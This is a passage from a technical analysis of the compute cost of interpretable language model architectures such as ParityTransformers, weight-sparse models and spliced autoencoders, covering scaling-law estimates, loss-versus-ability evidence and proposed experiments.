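The large dense model is a poor reference even with its schedule completed and its loss matched. It has 1.31 billion parameters and was trained on 3.0 billion tokens, or 2.3 tokens per parameter, whereas compute-optimal training uses about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text should reach the same loss with less compute.

The two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the tax. With their published constants, a model of 1.31 billion parameters trained on 3.0 billion tokens has a predicted reducible loss of 1.23 nats. A model of about 260 million parameters trained on 8.7 billion tokens has the same predicted loss but uses 58% of the compute, so the tax is 8.1 divided by 0.58, or 14. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller model uses 62% of the compute, and the tax is 13. The first result equals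 the top of the published range only by coincidence, since Mack and colleagues keep the dense model at the ParityTransformer's size.

Both sets of constants come from models trained on different text with a different tokenizer and optimizer, so these results are only illustrative. The public models allow a more direct test. The dense model in *vanilla-small-20B* has 202.5 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes about the same compute as training 1.31 billion parameters on 3.0 billion tokens (2.43 × 10¹⁹ against 2.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of 6). Both published fits predict that the smaller model's loss should be 0.06 to 0.09 nats lower, but it ended at 2.853, about 0.025 nats higher.

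So short training raises the large dense model's loss by less than the published constants imply. The optimum for these runs must lie between the two sizes. If the published curves have the right shape and only their optimum is misplaced, the two measured losses imply that a dense model of about 520 million parameters, trained on about 6 billion tokens, would match the large model's loss. It would save about a fifth of the compute, instead of two fifths. The tax then rises by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3.

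This estimate relies on two points and a borrowed curve shape, and the small dense model may not have been trained as well as it could be. It used the ParityTransformer's learning rate, which is twice the peak that Mack and colleagues chose for their own small dense model. It needed 3.3 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.135 during training, while theirs needed 2.13 billion. A high learning rate does more harm in the middle of a run than at the end, so this gap doesn't prove that a lower rate would improve the final loss. If it did, the best dense size would be smaller and the tax somewhat larger.

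With both corrections, the large two-level ParityTransformer takes 8 to 9 times the compute of a well-proportioned dense model with the same loss. The loss mismatch had made the tax look too large, and the oversized dense model had made it look too small by a similar amount. For the variant used in the interpretability tests, only the correction for the oversized dense model applies, and the tax is about 10. Relying on the published constants rather than the small public run raises the first figure to about 12 and the second to 13 or 14.

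The loss gap gives a second estimate of the same quantity. After 20 billion tokens, the large dense model has a loss of 2.542 and the ParityTransformer 2.796, a gap of 0.254 nats. The dense model saw 15 tokens per parameter, close enough to the optimum to place it on the reference curve. With either published fit, the gap converts to a backward multiplier of about 5.4, and including the slower processing raises it to 6.6. This is lower than the first estimate of 8 to 9, but it depends on the value used for the irreducible loss, and neither fit was made on this text. A higher irreducible loss would raise the estimate.

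The ParityTransformer's own proportions may not be ideal either. It was trained on 15 tokens per parameter, which is sensible for a dense model, but nobody has established the best ratio for a model with these bottlenecks. The large model's card, *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B* (CayleySAE is the cards' name for the bottleneck), lists a loss of 3.169 after 3.15 billion tokens, with the learning rate still at its peak. The small two-level model used about the same compute and completed its schedule, but its loss was only slightly lower, at 3.158. The large model would very probably have done better with a schedule that ended at 3.15 billion tokens. ParityTransformers, too, may benefit from being larger and training on fewer tokens, and a better-proportioned one would have a smaller tax.

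### Hardware, optimizer and single runs

The time ratios measure seconds, not operations, so they depend on the chip and on how good the software is. At 1.3 billion parameters, the bottleneck that stores its dictionary and scores all of it takes 3.15 times as long per token as the dense model, while the two-level ParityTransformer takes 1.22 times as long. Most of that difference comes from the hierarchy and from code optimized for the hardware, so further engineering could lower the 1.22 as well.

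The ratio for the small three-level model is easy to confirm. *cayley-small-3L-mlp_in-20B* gives 328,000 tokens per second on two H200s, and the matching dense run processed about 695,000 on the same number of chips. The dense run was thus about 2.1 times as fast, close to the paper's 2.06. The other ParityTransformers trained on different hardware. The large one used eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, and the small two-level one used eight A100s, according to *cayley-small-2L-mlp_in-20B*. Their training times therefore can't replace the controlled measurement, and the ratio could differ on those chips.

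Measuring compute in chip time instead of FLOP also weakens the case for a smaller dense reference. At the speeds in the paper, the 200-million-parameter dense model would take about a fifth more chip time for its 20 billion tokens than the large one would for its 3.0 billion. The number of operations is nearly the same, but the smaller model takes longer because small matrices use these chips less efficiently. A 520-million-parameter dense model would lose some of its advantage in the same way, so the correction of 1.2 to 1.3 is likely to be a little smaller in time than in FLOP.

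All these runs used Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, usually together with AdamW for the other parameters. If Muon helps dense models more or less than it helps ParityTransformers, the tax would change with a different optimizer, but nobody has tested this. The dense and sparse models were also tuned to different degrees. Mack and colleagues chose the 3.0-billion-token budget by extrapolating from initial sweeps over the dense model's settings, which is more care than many baselines get, but they tested only one completed schedule at that size.

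Each configuration was also trained only once. The earlier large ParityTransformer, which encoded word position differently, had a loss 0.015 nats lower during training, equivalent to 8 to 10% of the dense tokens. Training of the current one switched to a larger sample of the same data partway through. For the small three-level model, the paper reports the best evaluation loss of the run, 3.133, while the last was 3.146. None of this could change a tax of 8 to 2 or 30, but it makes the decimal place in 6.7 and 9.4 meaningless.

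The ParityTransformer's extra training tokens don't add to its inference compute. Compared with a dense model of its own size, it only takes more time per token. Mack and colleagues measured this slowdown as a factor of 1.22 in training but didn't measure it in inference. If the same factor applies, the inference multiplier is 1.22. Compared with a well-proportioned dense model of about 520 million parameters, however, the ParityTransformer runs 2.5 times as many parameters on each token, so its inference multiplier would be closer to 3.

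## Whether equal loss means equal ability

A conversion to dense-model compute uses only the interpretable model's measured loss. Readers then take that model to be as capable as the smaller dense model with the same loss. This assumes that two models with equal average loss can do the same things, which is well supported among dense models of one family but much less so for models with altered internals.

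### One average, two kinds of damage

Suppose a dense model has an average loss of 2.00 nats per token on a text in which 5% of the tokens depend on rare knowledge, such as the year of a treaty. The model gives the correct token a probability of 90% in these cases. Two modifications each raise the average loss by 0.20 nats. One adds 0.20 nats to the loss on every token, while the other adds 4 nats only to the loss on these knowledge-dependent tokens.

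| | Loss on ordinary tokens (95%) | Loss on rare tokens (5%) | Average loss | Probability of the correct rare token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.10 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 90% |
| Damage spread evenly | 2.30 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 74% |
| Damage to rare tokens only | 2.10 | 4.11 | 2.20 | 1.6% |

If each model answers with its most probable token, the model with evenly spread damage still gets the treaty dates right, while the other gets nearly all of them wrong. Because their losses are equal, the reference curve gives both the same equivalent dense compute.

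Evenly spread damage matters more when answers are long. An extra loss of 0.20 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 20 tokens, so the chance of sampling one exact 20-token answer falls by a factor of 55. The same extra loss would barely affect multiple-choice scores. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned vectors, similarly distinguishes generating text, where small errors accumulate, from scoring answers the model is given, where they don't.

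### What the supporting evidence covers

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the best support for the view that equal loss means equal ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on one English and Chinese corpus and tested them on 12 tasks. Their three longest runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used up to 3 trillion tokens, and they tested these models at regular intervals. The scores of all three fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, so a small model late in training did about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss earlier. On the TriviaQA question set, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996.

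Another 28 models, each trained to the end of its schedule, largely followed the same curves. Published results for the LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, did too, except that the largest model did worse than smaller ones at equal loss early in its training.

The evidence is thinner for hard tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The 28 completed models were all near chance on these tasks, so the evidence comes from the three long runs. Because of this threshold, the effect of a given rise in loss depends on the starting loss. In these models, a rise from 2.1 to 2.3 nats would remove all measurable ability on MMLU, but a rise from 2.5 to 2.7 would remove none because models at 2.5 already score no better than chance.

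Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, so their result justifies inferring a dense model's ability from its loss. It doesn't show that a model with a sparse bottleneck, or with nearly all its weights at zero, would have the same ability at the same loss. They also point out that a task score depends on the loss on the answer given the question, which needn't follow the average loss over a corpus.

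The closest evidence for a model with altered internals comes from 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues found that the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens correlate strongly, about as strongly as those of dense models trained from different random seeds. They call this preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly.

The comparison between seeds shows how much dense models disagree by chance. But much of any such correlation arises because some tokens are hard for every model and others are easy. In the example above, if the losses on ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the losses of the model that lost its rare knowledge would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the original's. A correlation also can't show whether the disagreements are random or concentrated on one kind of token. And the text was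 Python code, which tests little factual knowledge.

Gao and colleagues also found a specific failure that sparse and dense models share. They worked out from a circuit in a sparse model that the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence of similar ability than a correlation, though it concerns a single behaviour.

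*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports task scores for a milder change, a small training penalty that makes activations sparser. At half a billion parameters, the sparse and ordinary models both averaged 40.4% over seven tasks. One was 3.6 points ahead on ARC-easy (school science questions) and the other was 1.9 points ahead on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), but the paper finds no significant differences, so these gaps may be noise. The penalty is deliberately conservative, so the results may not carry over to a model that passes only 48 features to each MLP.

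### Equal loss with different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to train models with the same loss but different abilities. They used masked language models, which fill in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one, and trained them mostly on artificial languages simple enough for them to calculate the lowest possible loss. A transformer with ordinary training reached a loss of 3.204, and another of the same size, trained with an added objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, reached 3.206.

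They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to recover hidden grammatical categories. It scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another with the ordinary model, compared with 83.1% and 42.3% with the spoiled model. Larger models also scored 2 to 7 points higher than smaller ones at almost the same loss, depending on the language.

These differences are in the activations and hardly at all in the predictions. At the lowest possible loss, every model assigns the same probabilities, so any two would complete a given text equally well. The result therefore matters most to someone who plans to fine-tune an interpretable model or train classifiers on its activations, and less to someone who only prompts it. This may be why Du and colleagues, who used prompts, found no advantage for larger models. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a deep, narrow transformer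 did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss, and that change of architecture is small compared with setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a related effect in ordinary language models. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reached a loss of 2.609 nats with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with a weight decay of 1.0. On the curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, that gap converts to a multiplier of about 1.9, as if the stronger weight decay had wasted about half the compute. Yet the model trained with the stronger weight decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Across the whole study, lower loss tended to go with better results, so the finding mainly weakens conclusions drawn from small gaps in loss.

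### The ParityTransformer's task scores

Mack and colleagues gave the same tasks to ParityTransformers and dense models with nearly equal loss. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that people need the whole text to guess the word. The Pile is a large mixed corpus of English text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

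| | Validation loss | Pile perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense | 2.828 | 18.23 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Large, two levels | 2.808 | 17.65 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| Large, two levels, auxiliary losses | 2.842 | 18.56 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| Small dense | 3.135 | 26.43 | 34.6% | 22.9% |
| Small, three levels | 3.133 | 25.89 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Small, two levels | 3.158 | 24.57 | 35.0% | 21.9% |

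Mack and colleagues conclude that ParityTransformers match or outperform the dense baseline on all metrics. This is true of the plain large model and the small three-level one, but not of the variant trained with two extra penalties (the auxiliary losses in the table), which they used for most of their interpretability tests.

On LAMBADA, the variant scores 2.9 points below the dense model, though its loss is only 0.014 nats higher. Between the small and large dense models, the LAMBADA score rises by 6.4 points while the loss falls by 0.307 nats, so a difference of 0.014 nats should account for only about 0.3 points. If Mack and colleagues used the standard test set of about 5,150 passages, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the choice of passages is unlikely to explain the gap. A different training seed might still change the gap. On HellaSwag, the variant scores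 slightly above the dense model.

A tax based on LAMBADA would differ from one based on loss. On a straight line between the two dense models, the variant's score of 26.4% corresponds to a loss of about 2.97 nats. With the published constants, a dense model reaches that loss with about half the compute it needs to reach the variant's actual loss of 2.842, so the variant's tax would be about twice as large. The plain large model's LAMBADA score corresponds to a dense loss of about 2.74, which takes about 1.5 times as much compute to reach as its actual loss of 2.808, so its tax would be about a third smaller. Both corrections are rough, because the line is based on only two models and one standard error on LAMBADA corresponds to about 0.04 nats.

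Which model has the lower loss can depend on the text used to measure it. The small two-level model is 0.023 nats worse than the small dense one on held-out educational web pages, but 0.073 nats better on the Pile, as calculated from perplexity. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites a similar problem with task scores, which may not improve predictably with more pretraining data when the task differs a lot from that data.

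### Spliced models are damaged, not undertrained

The assumption is more doubtful for an autoencoder spliced into a finished model. Gao and colleagues equate spliced GPT-4 with a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, but the two may have different abilities. Splicing doesn't change GPT-4's weights, which may still store many rare facts that a smaller model never learned. The spliced model may instead fail on something easy because the autoencoder has no feature for it.

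Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide evidence that a model's knowledge survives a large increase in loss. They spliced seven autoencoders at once into Llama-3.1-8B, which raised its loss to 7.83 nats. Splicing in five autoencoders at other layers raised it to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. Judged by loss alone, both spliced models are comparable to a model that has barely begun training.

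With the seven autoencoders in place, training small low-rank adjustments to the model's weights on 15 million tokens lowered the loss to 2.78 nats. The training used the intact model's predictions, which carry more information than text alone. But even with that advantage, a nearly untrained model couldn't get close to 2.78 nats on so little data, so most of what Llama had learned must still have been there after the autoencoders were inserted.

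They also tested Google's Gemma-2 models on standard tasks with and without an autoencoder. The standard errors in this table are between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

| Model | MMLU, intact | MMLU, spliced | HellaSwag, intact | HellaSwag, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The damage varies inconsistently across tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model loses 1.2 points on MMLU and 4.3 on HellaSwag, while the 9-billion-parameter model loses 5.8 and 2.9. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

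The intact models can serve as rough dense baselines. The spliced 27B model scores about the same as the intact 9B model on HellaSwag, but nearly halfway from the intact 9B model to the intact 27B model on MMLU, so a single smaller dense model would be unlikely to match it on both tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Gemma models differ in more than size and none of the pairs have matched losses.

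Loss and task scores tend to recover together. The low-rank adjustments closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap for single autoencoders and restored 26 to 45% of the points lost on MMLU and HellaSwag. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with the autoencoder, since the adjusted models also scored higher without it in five of the six cases. Although the average loss fell, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustments increased the loss on 37% of individual tokens.

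In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which loss was a poor guide to task scores. They trained autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. On held-out image captions, the share of loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. Splicing the autoencoder in at the image tokens lowered accuracy on visual question answering only slightly, but splicing it in at every token reduced accuracy to nearly chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

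According to Rajaram and colleagues, this probably happened because the autoencoders were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions, while the tests used more complex multiple-choice questions. Loss recovered is a generous score, and they measured it on captions instead of the test questions, so the result isn't a clean counterexample to the equal-loss assumption. But it shows that a spliced model can fail abruptly on text unlike the autoencoder's training data. There is no particular reason to expect the same failure from a smaller dense model trained on the full range of text.

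### A test that would settle it

The direct test is to compare the interpretable model with real dense models of equal loss, on individual tokens and on tasks:

1. Train at least two dense models from different seeds until their loss matches the interpretable model's on the same held-out tokens, ideally to within 0.005 nats. For a spliced model, they should share the original's architecture and training data.
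2. Subtract the dense loss from the interpretable model's loss on every token. The differences average roughly zero, so what matters is where they fall. Group the tokens by how rare they are, by their position in the passage, and by how much a larger dense model improves on them. Compare the average difference in each group with the difference between the two dense models.
3. Give all the models the same tasks, including some that require long answers. Choose tasks on which the dense models score well above chance.
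4. Where scores differ, find the compute at which a dense model matches the interpretable model on that task.

The task comparison requires large tests. When two models each score around 50%, a test needs about 20,000 questions for a difference of one percentage point to be twice its standard error, or fewer if the models tend to get the same questions right.

Tasks with a threshold, such as MMLU, are especially useful for testing spliced models. If splicing raises a model's loss above the threshold for its family and the model still answers well, then it has an ability that the dense model of equal loss lacks, and the compute figure understates what it can do.

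OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4 with the series of smaller models it already trained. Anyone could start with the public ParityTransformers and their dense counterparts. If the differences within each group of tokens are no larger than those between dense models trained with different seeds, and the task scores agree, a single multiplier is enough. Otherwise, researchers need to report a separate tax for each task.

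## Whether a multiplier measured on small models holds for larger ones

The published taxes for weight-sparse models and the ParityTransformer come from models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters. The models people most want to understand are far larger, so applying these figures to them requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude of compute. A single multiplier holds at every scale only if the interpretable and dense models' scaling curves have the same exponent and the same irreducible loss. Nobody has yet shown this for a model built to be interpretable.

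### When the curves aren't parallel

Let the dense models follow E + K · C^(−g) and the interpretable models E′ + K′ · C^(−g′), as before. If the floors E and E′ are equal, a dense model trained with compute C and an interpretable one trained with compute C′ have the same loss when K′ · C′^(−g′) = K · C^(−g). Solving for C′ and dividing by C shows that the forward multiplier grows in proportion to

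C^(g/g′ − 1)

With a dense exponent of 0.154 and an interpretable exponent of 0.14, the tax grows as dense compute to the power 0.1. A 10,000-fold increase in dense compute therefore multiplies the tax by 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, so a tax of 10 becomes about 25.

If the exponents are equal but the interpretable floor is higher by Δ nats, the forward multiplier is proportional to

(R/(R − Δ))^(1/g)

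where R is the dense model's reducible loss. As R falls towards Δ, the multiplier grows without limit.

The table applies both formulas to the dense curve of Hoffmann and colleagues. Every row starts with a forward multiplier of 10.

| Dense compute (FLOP) | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 5.4 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense loss (nats) | 2.69 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| Tax, same exponent and floor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
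| Tax, interpretable exponent 0.14 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| Tax, interpretable exponent 0.17 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Tax, interpretable floor 0.1 nats higher | 10 | 22 | 160 |

In the last row, the tax becomes infinite at a loss of 1.79 nats, which a dense model reaches with about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the row with the exponent of 0.17, the tax falls with scale, so a measurement on small models can also overstate the tax on larger ones.

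These differences would matter for the plan to build a weight-sparse model at the level of GPT-3. The dense model that matches the example sparse model with a million nonzero weights takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 400,000 times as much. If the exponents were 0.154 and 0.14, a tax of 100 to 1,000 on the small model would grow to 360 to 3,600 at GPT-3's level. The sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would then take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, instead of the 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ it would take if the tax stayed constant.

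It isn't clear whether loss floors can differ between architectures. If the irreducible loss is just the unpredictability of the text, every architecture should have the same floor, and scaling studies often assume this. But a model that can pass only 48 features to each MLP, however large it grows, could have a different floor. Whether it does may depend on which constraint the designers hold fixed as they scale up. A tax measured with 48 active features at every size therefore may not apply to a family of models in which that number grows.

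### A constant gap is a growing tax

If researchers train an interpretable and a dense model at each of several sizes and the loss gap stays the same, the interpretability tax grows with size. Larger models are closer to the loss floor, where the same gap corresponds to a larger multiple of compute.

Suppose the gap at equal compute is 0.20 nats at every scale. At the three dense losses in the table, the backward multiplier is 3.3, 9 and 50. The forward multiplier rises much faster, from 4.3 to 30 to about 86,000, because a constant gap makes the interpretable model's loss floor 0.20 nats higher than the dense model's, and the last dense loss is only 0.24 nats above the dense floor.

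For the backward multiplier to stay at 10, the loss gap must shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, from 0.43 nats to 0.21 to 0.10. A team that halves its loss gap while scaling up 100-fold may therefore not have reduced the tax.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Work on algorithmic progress has measured the same kind of multiplier with better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, and tests this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced. With the loss floor set at 1.9 nats for both, the fitted exponents are 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times to reach 2.5 nats. Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets, the factor is about 77.

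Many changes to the transformer itself had little effect on the exponent. Putting back four older components, including the activation function and the way the model encodes word position, lowered it only from 0.093 to 0.089. The paper treats this difference as negligible, but if these exponents are exact, it would raise a multiplier by half over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A sparsity constraint might behave like one of these changes or like the switch to LSTMs, and we can't tell which from a measurement at a single size.

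Small errors in the exponents also have large effects after extrapolation. The paper estimates that all the innovations it considers together give a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs at 2023 compute budgets. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the estimated gain to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

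An exponent from another study is therefore of little use. The paper cites a replication by Porian and colleagues that found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for ordinary transformers. That range of 0.014 is as large as the difference that turned a tax of 10 into 25 above. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. The paper also acknowledges that LSTMs might scale better if they were better tuned, since few people have studied how to scale them. A new interpretable architecture might also scale better with more tuning, since its developers know less about training it at larger sizes than about training dense transformers.

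For mixture-of-experts models, even whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the training setup. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained these models on a fixed 130 billion tokens and predicted that their advantage over dense models would disappear above a certain size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, increased the number of tokens with model size and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimate that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match the best mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and over 40 times as much to match one trained with more than 10²⁵. They attribute the earlier result to the fixed token count, which leaves large enough models of both types undertrained, and say that undertraining hurts dense models less.

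Krajewski and colleagues assume the same loss floor for both architectures. Their fitted constants give compute exponents of about 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.0633 for dense ones. This 2% difference alone would raise the saving by about a quarter between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from letting the experts become smaller and more numerous as the budget grows. Their largest runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimated 40-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP depends on extending both curves by five orders of magnitude.

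Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found that the saving grows with compute, using over 300 models. They predicted a saving of more than sevenfold for one design at 10²² FLOP. To test this in a larger run, they trained a model of that design with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The first ended with a slightly lower training loss, which supports the predicted saving at that size. The result is weaker evidence for the trend at larger sizes, because their loss curves have no floor.

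Other work treats the mixture-of-experts saving as constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a fixed factor of 2 taken from the literature, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and not its exponents. Researchers disagree about the trend even for this widely used architecture, so a trend for interpretable models based on one or two sizes deserves little confidence.

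### A width-sparsity law from 35 small models

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports the largest grid of activation-sparse models discussed here. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP keeps the values of its k most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The grid covers seven MLP widths, from M = 1 to 64 times the width of the residual stream, and five settings of k: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit.

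They fitted the final losses with

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

and report an R² of 0.944, meaning that the formula accounts for 94.4% of the variance in the losses. To keep the loss constant, the width has to grow as k shrinks, by the ratio of k values raised to the power 0.015/0.038, or about 0.4. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the width. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a path towards larger interpretable models.

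The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models, and the paper's own comparison with a dense model gives a larger tax. The sparse model chosen for study, with M = 32 and k = 8, has the same loss as a model with M = 4 and no limit on active neurons, so matching the dense model took 8 times the width. If we count only the attention and MLP weights, that means 5.7 times the compute on the same number of tokens. The extra width adds this much compute because the model has to score every neuron before it can pick the top 8. In the mixture-of-experts models that the paper mentions for comparison, extra width can add very little compute.

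The fit may not include the dense models. As evidence that width and sparsity act separately, the paper reports that the table of losses has a largest singular value of 7.91. For a table like this one, the square of that number nearly equals the sum of the squared losses. That gives a typical loss of 1.50 nats if the table holds only the 28 sparse models, which matches the law's prediction. If it holds all 35 models, the typical loss would be 1.34 nats, which is lower than the law predicts for even the best sparse model. The paper describes the fit as covering all 35 models but doesn't explain what value of k the dense models get.

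The high R² comes mostly from width. Across the grid, widening the MLP lowers the predicted loss by about 15%, while going from k = 64 to k = 8 raises it by only 3%, or roughly 0.05 nats. For the model with M = 32 and k = 8, the law predicts a loss of 1.441 nats, but the measured loss is 1.466. That error of 0.025 nats is half the entire effect of sparsity and is equivalent to changing the width by a factor of about 1.6.

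With an error of this size, the fit can't show whether the gap between k = 8 and k = 64 shrinks with width or stays constant, which is the difference that matters most for larger models. Under the law, the gap shrinks from 0.051 nats at the smallest width to 0.043 at the largest. A constant gap of 0.047 nats would differ from the law by only 0.004 nats at either end. But the factor of 2.3 holds at every width under the law, while with a constant gap and a floor, the extra width needed would keep growing until no width was enough.

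The law has no irreducible loss, so it predicts that every doubling of width lowers the loss by 2.6%, with the loss approaching zero. Adding one common floor wouldn't show whether the constant factor holds for larger models, because the formula would still assume that the number of active neurons affects neither the floor nor the benefit of width. That assumption makes the factor constant, much as the form of the law chosen by Frantar and colleagues makes their multiplier constant. At M = 64 and k = 8, 22.9% of the neurons are dead, compared with 3.5% at M = 32, which suggests that the benefit of width may weaken.

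The grid also varies only one dimension of model size, MLP width. A dense model trained with 100 times the compute would normally have more layers, a wider residual stream and more training text. Korznikov and colleagues held all three fixed and used one random seed throughout. They acknowledge that using five layers and training on children's stories limits which features the models can learn, and they suggest training a larger model next. So far, the law describes how to trade MLP width for sparsity only in this small architecture.

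### Two ParityTransformers

Mack and colleagues found that a ParityTransformer needs 9.4 times as many training tokens as a dense model at 203 million parameters, and 6.7 times as many at 1.3 billion. There is little reason to believe that this ratio would fall to 1 after another 35,000-fold increase in compute, as a power law through these two points would imply.

Correcting the two ratios for the small dense model's unfinished schedule and for the mismatched losses would raise the small model's ratio and lower the large model's, making the drop steeper.

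A larger problem is that both ParityTransformers saw 20 billion tokens, about 100 per parameter for the small model and 15 for the large one. As with the early mixture-of-experts results, a fixed amount of data can create a trend. Suppose the bottleneck always makes a model predict as well as a dense one with 1/9.7 of its parameters. The compute tax, leaving aside slower processing, is then 9.7 at every size. But with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the token ratio after 20 billion tokens would be 20 for the small model and 6.7 for the large one. A small model trained this long gains little from more text, so a dense model of the same size needs relatively few tokens to match the small ParityTransformer.

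The observed fall is therefore compatible with a tax that doesn't depend on size, and even with one that grows. The slowdown per token is more likely to shrink with scale. It fell from 1.47 to 1.22 between the two sizes, and it should keep falling if the bottleneck's work grows more slowly than the rest of the model's. Some of that gain will disappear, though, if larger models need many more features.

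### What a study would need

To measure how the tax changes with scale, researchers need to train each architecture over at least two orders of magnitude of compute, for example from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. At each of about five compute budgets, they would train several model sizes and keep the lowest loss, as for any reference curve.

The dense sweep has to start with less compute than the interpretable sweep so that it includes a model matching the smallest interpretable model's loss. If that interpretable model is trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP and the tax is 10, the matching dense model is trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP. With a tax of several hundred, the dense sweep has to start several hundred times lower.

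Matched sweeps should use settings tuned separately for each architecture. Tian and colleagues first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and model size change with compute for each one. At large compute budgets, their mixture-of-experts models needed larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, and did best with less computation per token and more text. An interpretable model trained with settings tuned for dense models could fall further behind as size increases simply because those settings suit it less and less.

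A sweep over two orders of magnitude is enough to detect a modest trend. Over that range, a difference of 0.014 between the exponents changes the ratio of the reducible losses by about 7%, or 0.03 nats for a model 0.5 nats above the floor. Random variation between runs is less than a tenth of that, but poor tuning at one end of the sweep could easily produce an error of 0.03 nats.

Measurements over the same range can't identify the cause of the trend. In the example above, an exponent of 0.14 for the interpretable models raises the tax from 10 to 16 over a 100-fold increase in compute. A loss floor 0.06 nats higher, with equal exponents, produces the same rise. After another 100-fold increase, the tax is 25 in the first case and 45 in the second, and only the second eventually becomes infinite. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a wider sweep, or at least one much larger pair of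 models to test the prediction.

Researchers should leave out the largest runs and fit the curves twice, once with a shared exponent and floor and once with separate ones. If the shared fit predicts the omitted runs as well as the separate fit does, a single multiplier is a fair summary over the measured range. Otherwise, they should report the tax at several levels of dense compute.

This is feasible for the ParityTransformer. Training five model sizes at each of five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP would take about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of 6, roughly twice what the four published models took, and the dense sweep would take a similar amount. Weight-sparse models are harder to study this way, because a sweep whose compute includes the multiplications by zero matches only small dense runs. With a tax of 280, even a sparse run of 10²¹ FLOP matches a dense run of less than 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

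## Comparing taxes at a stated level of interpretability

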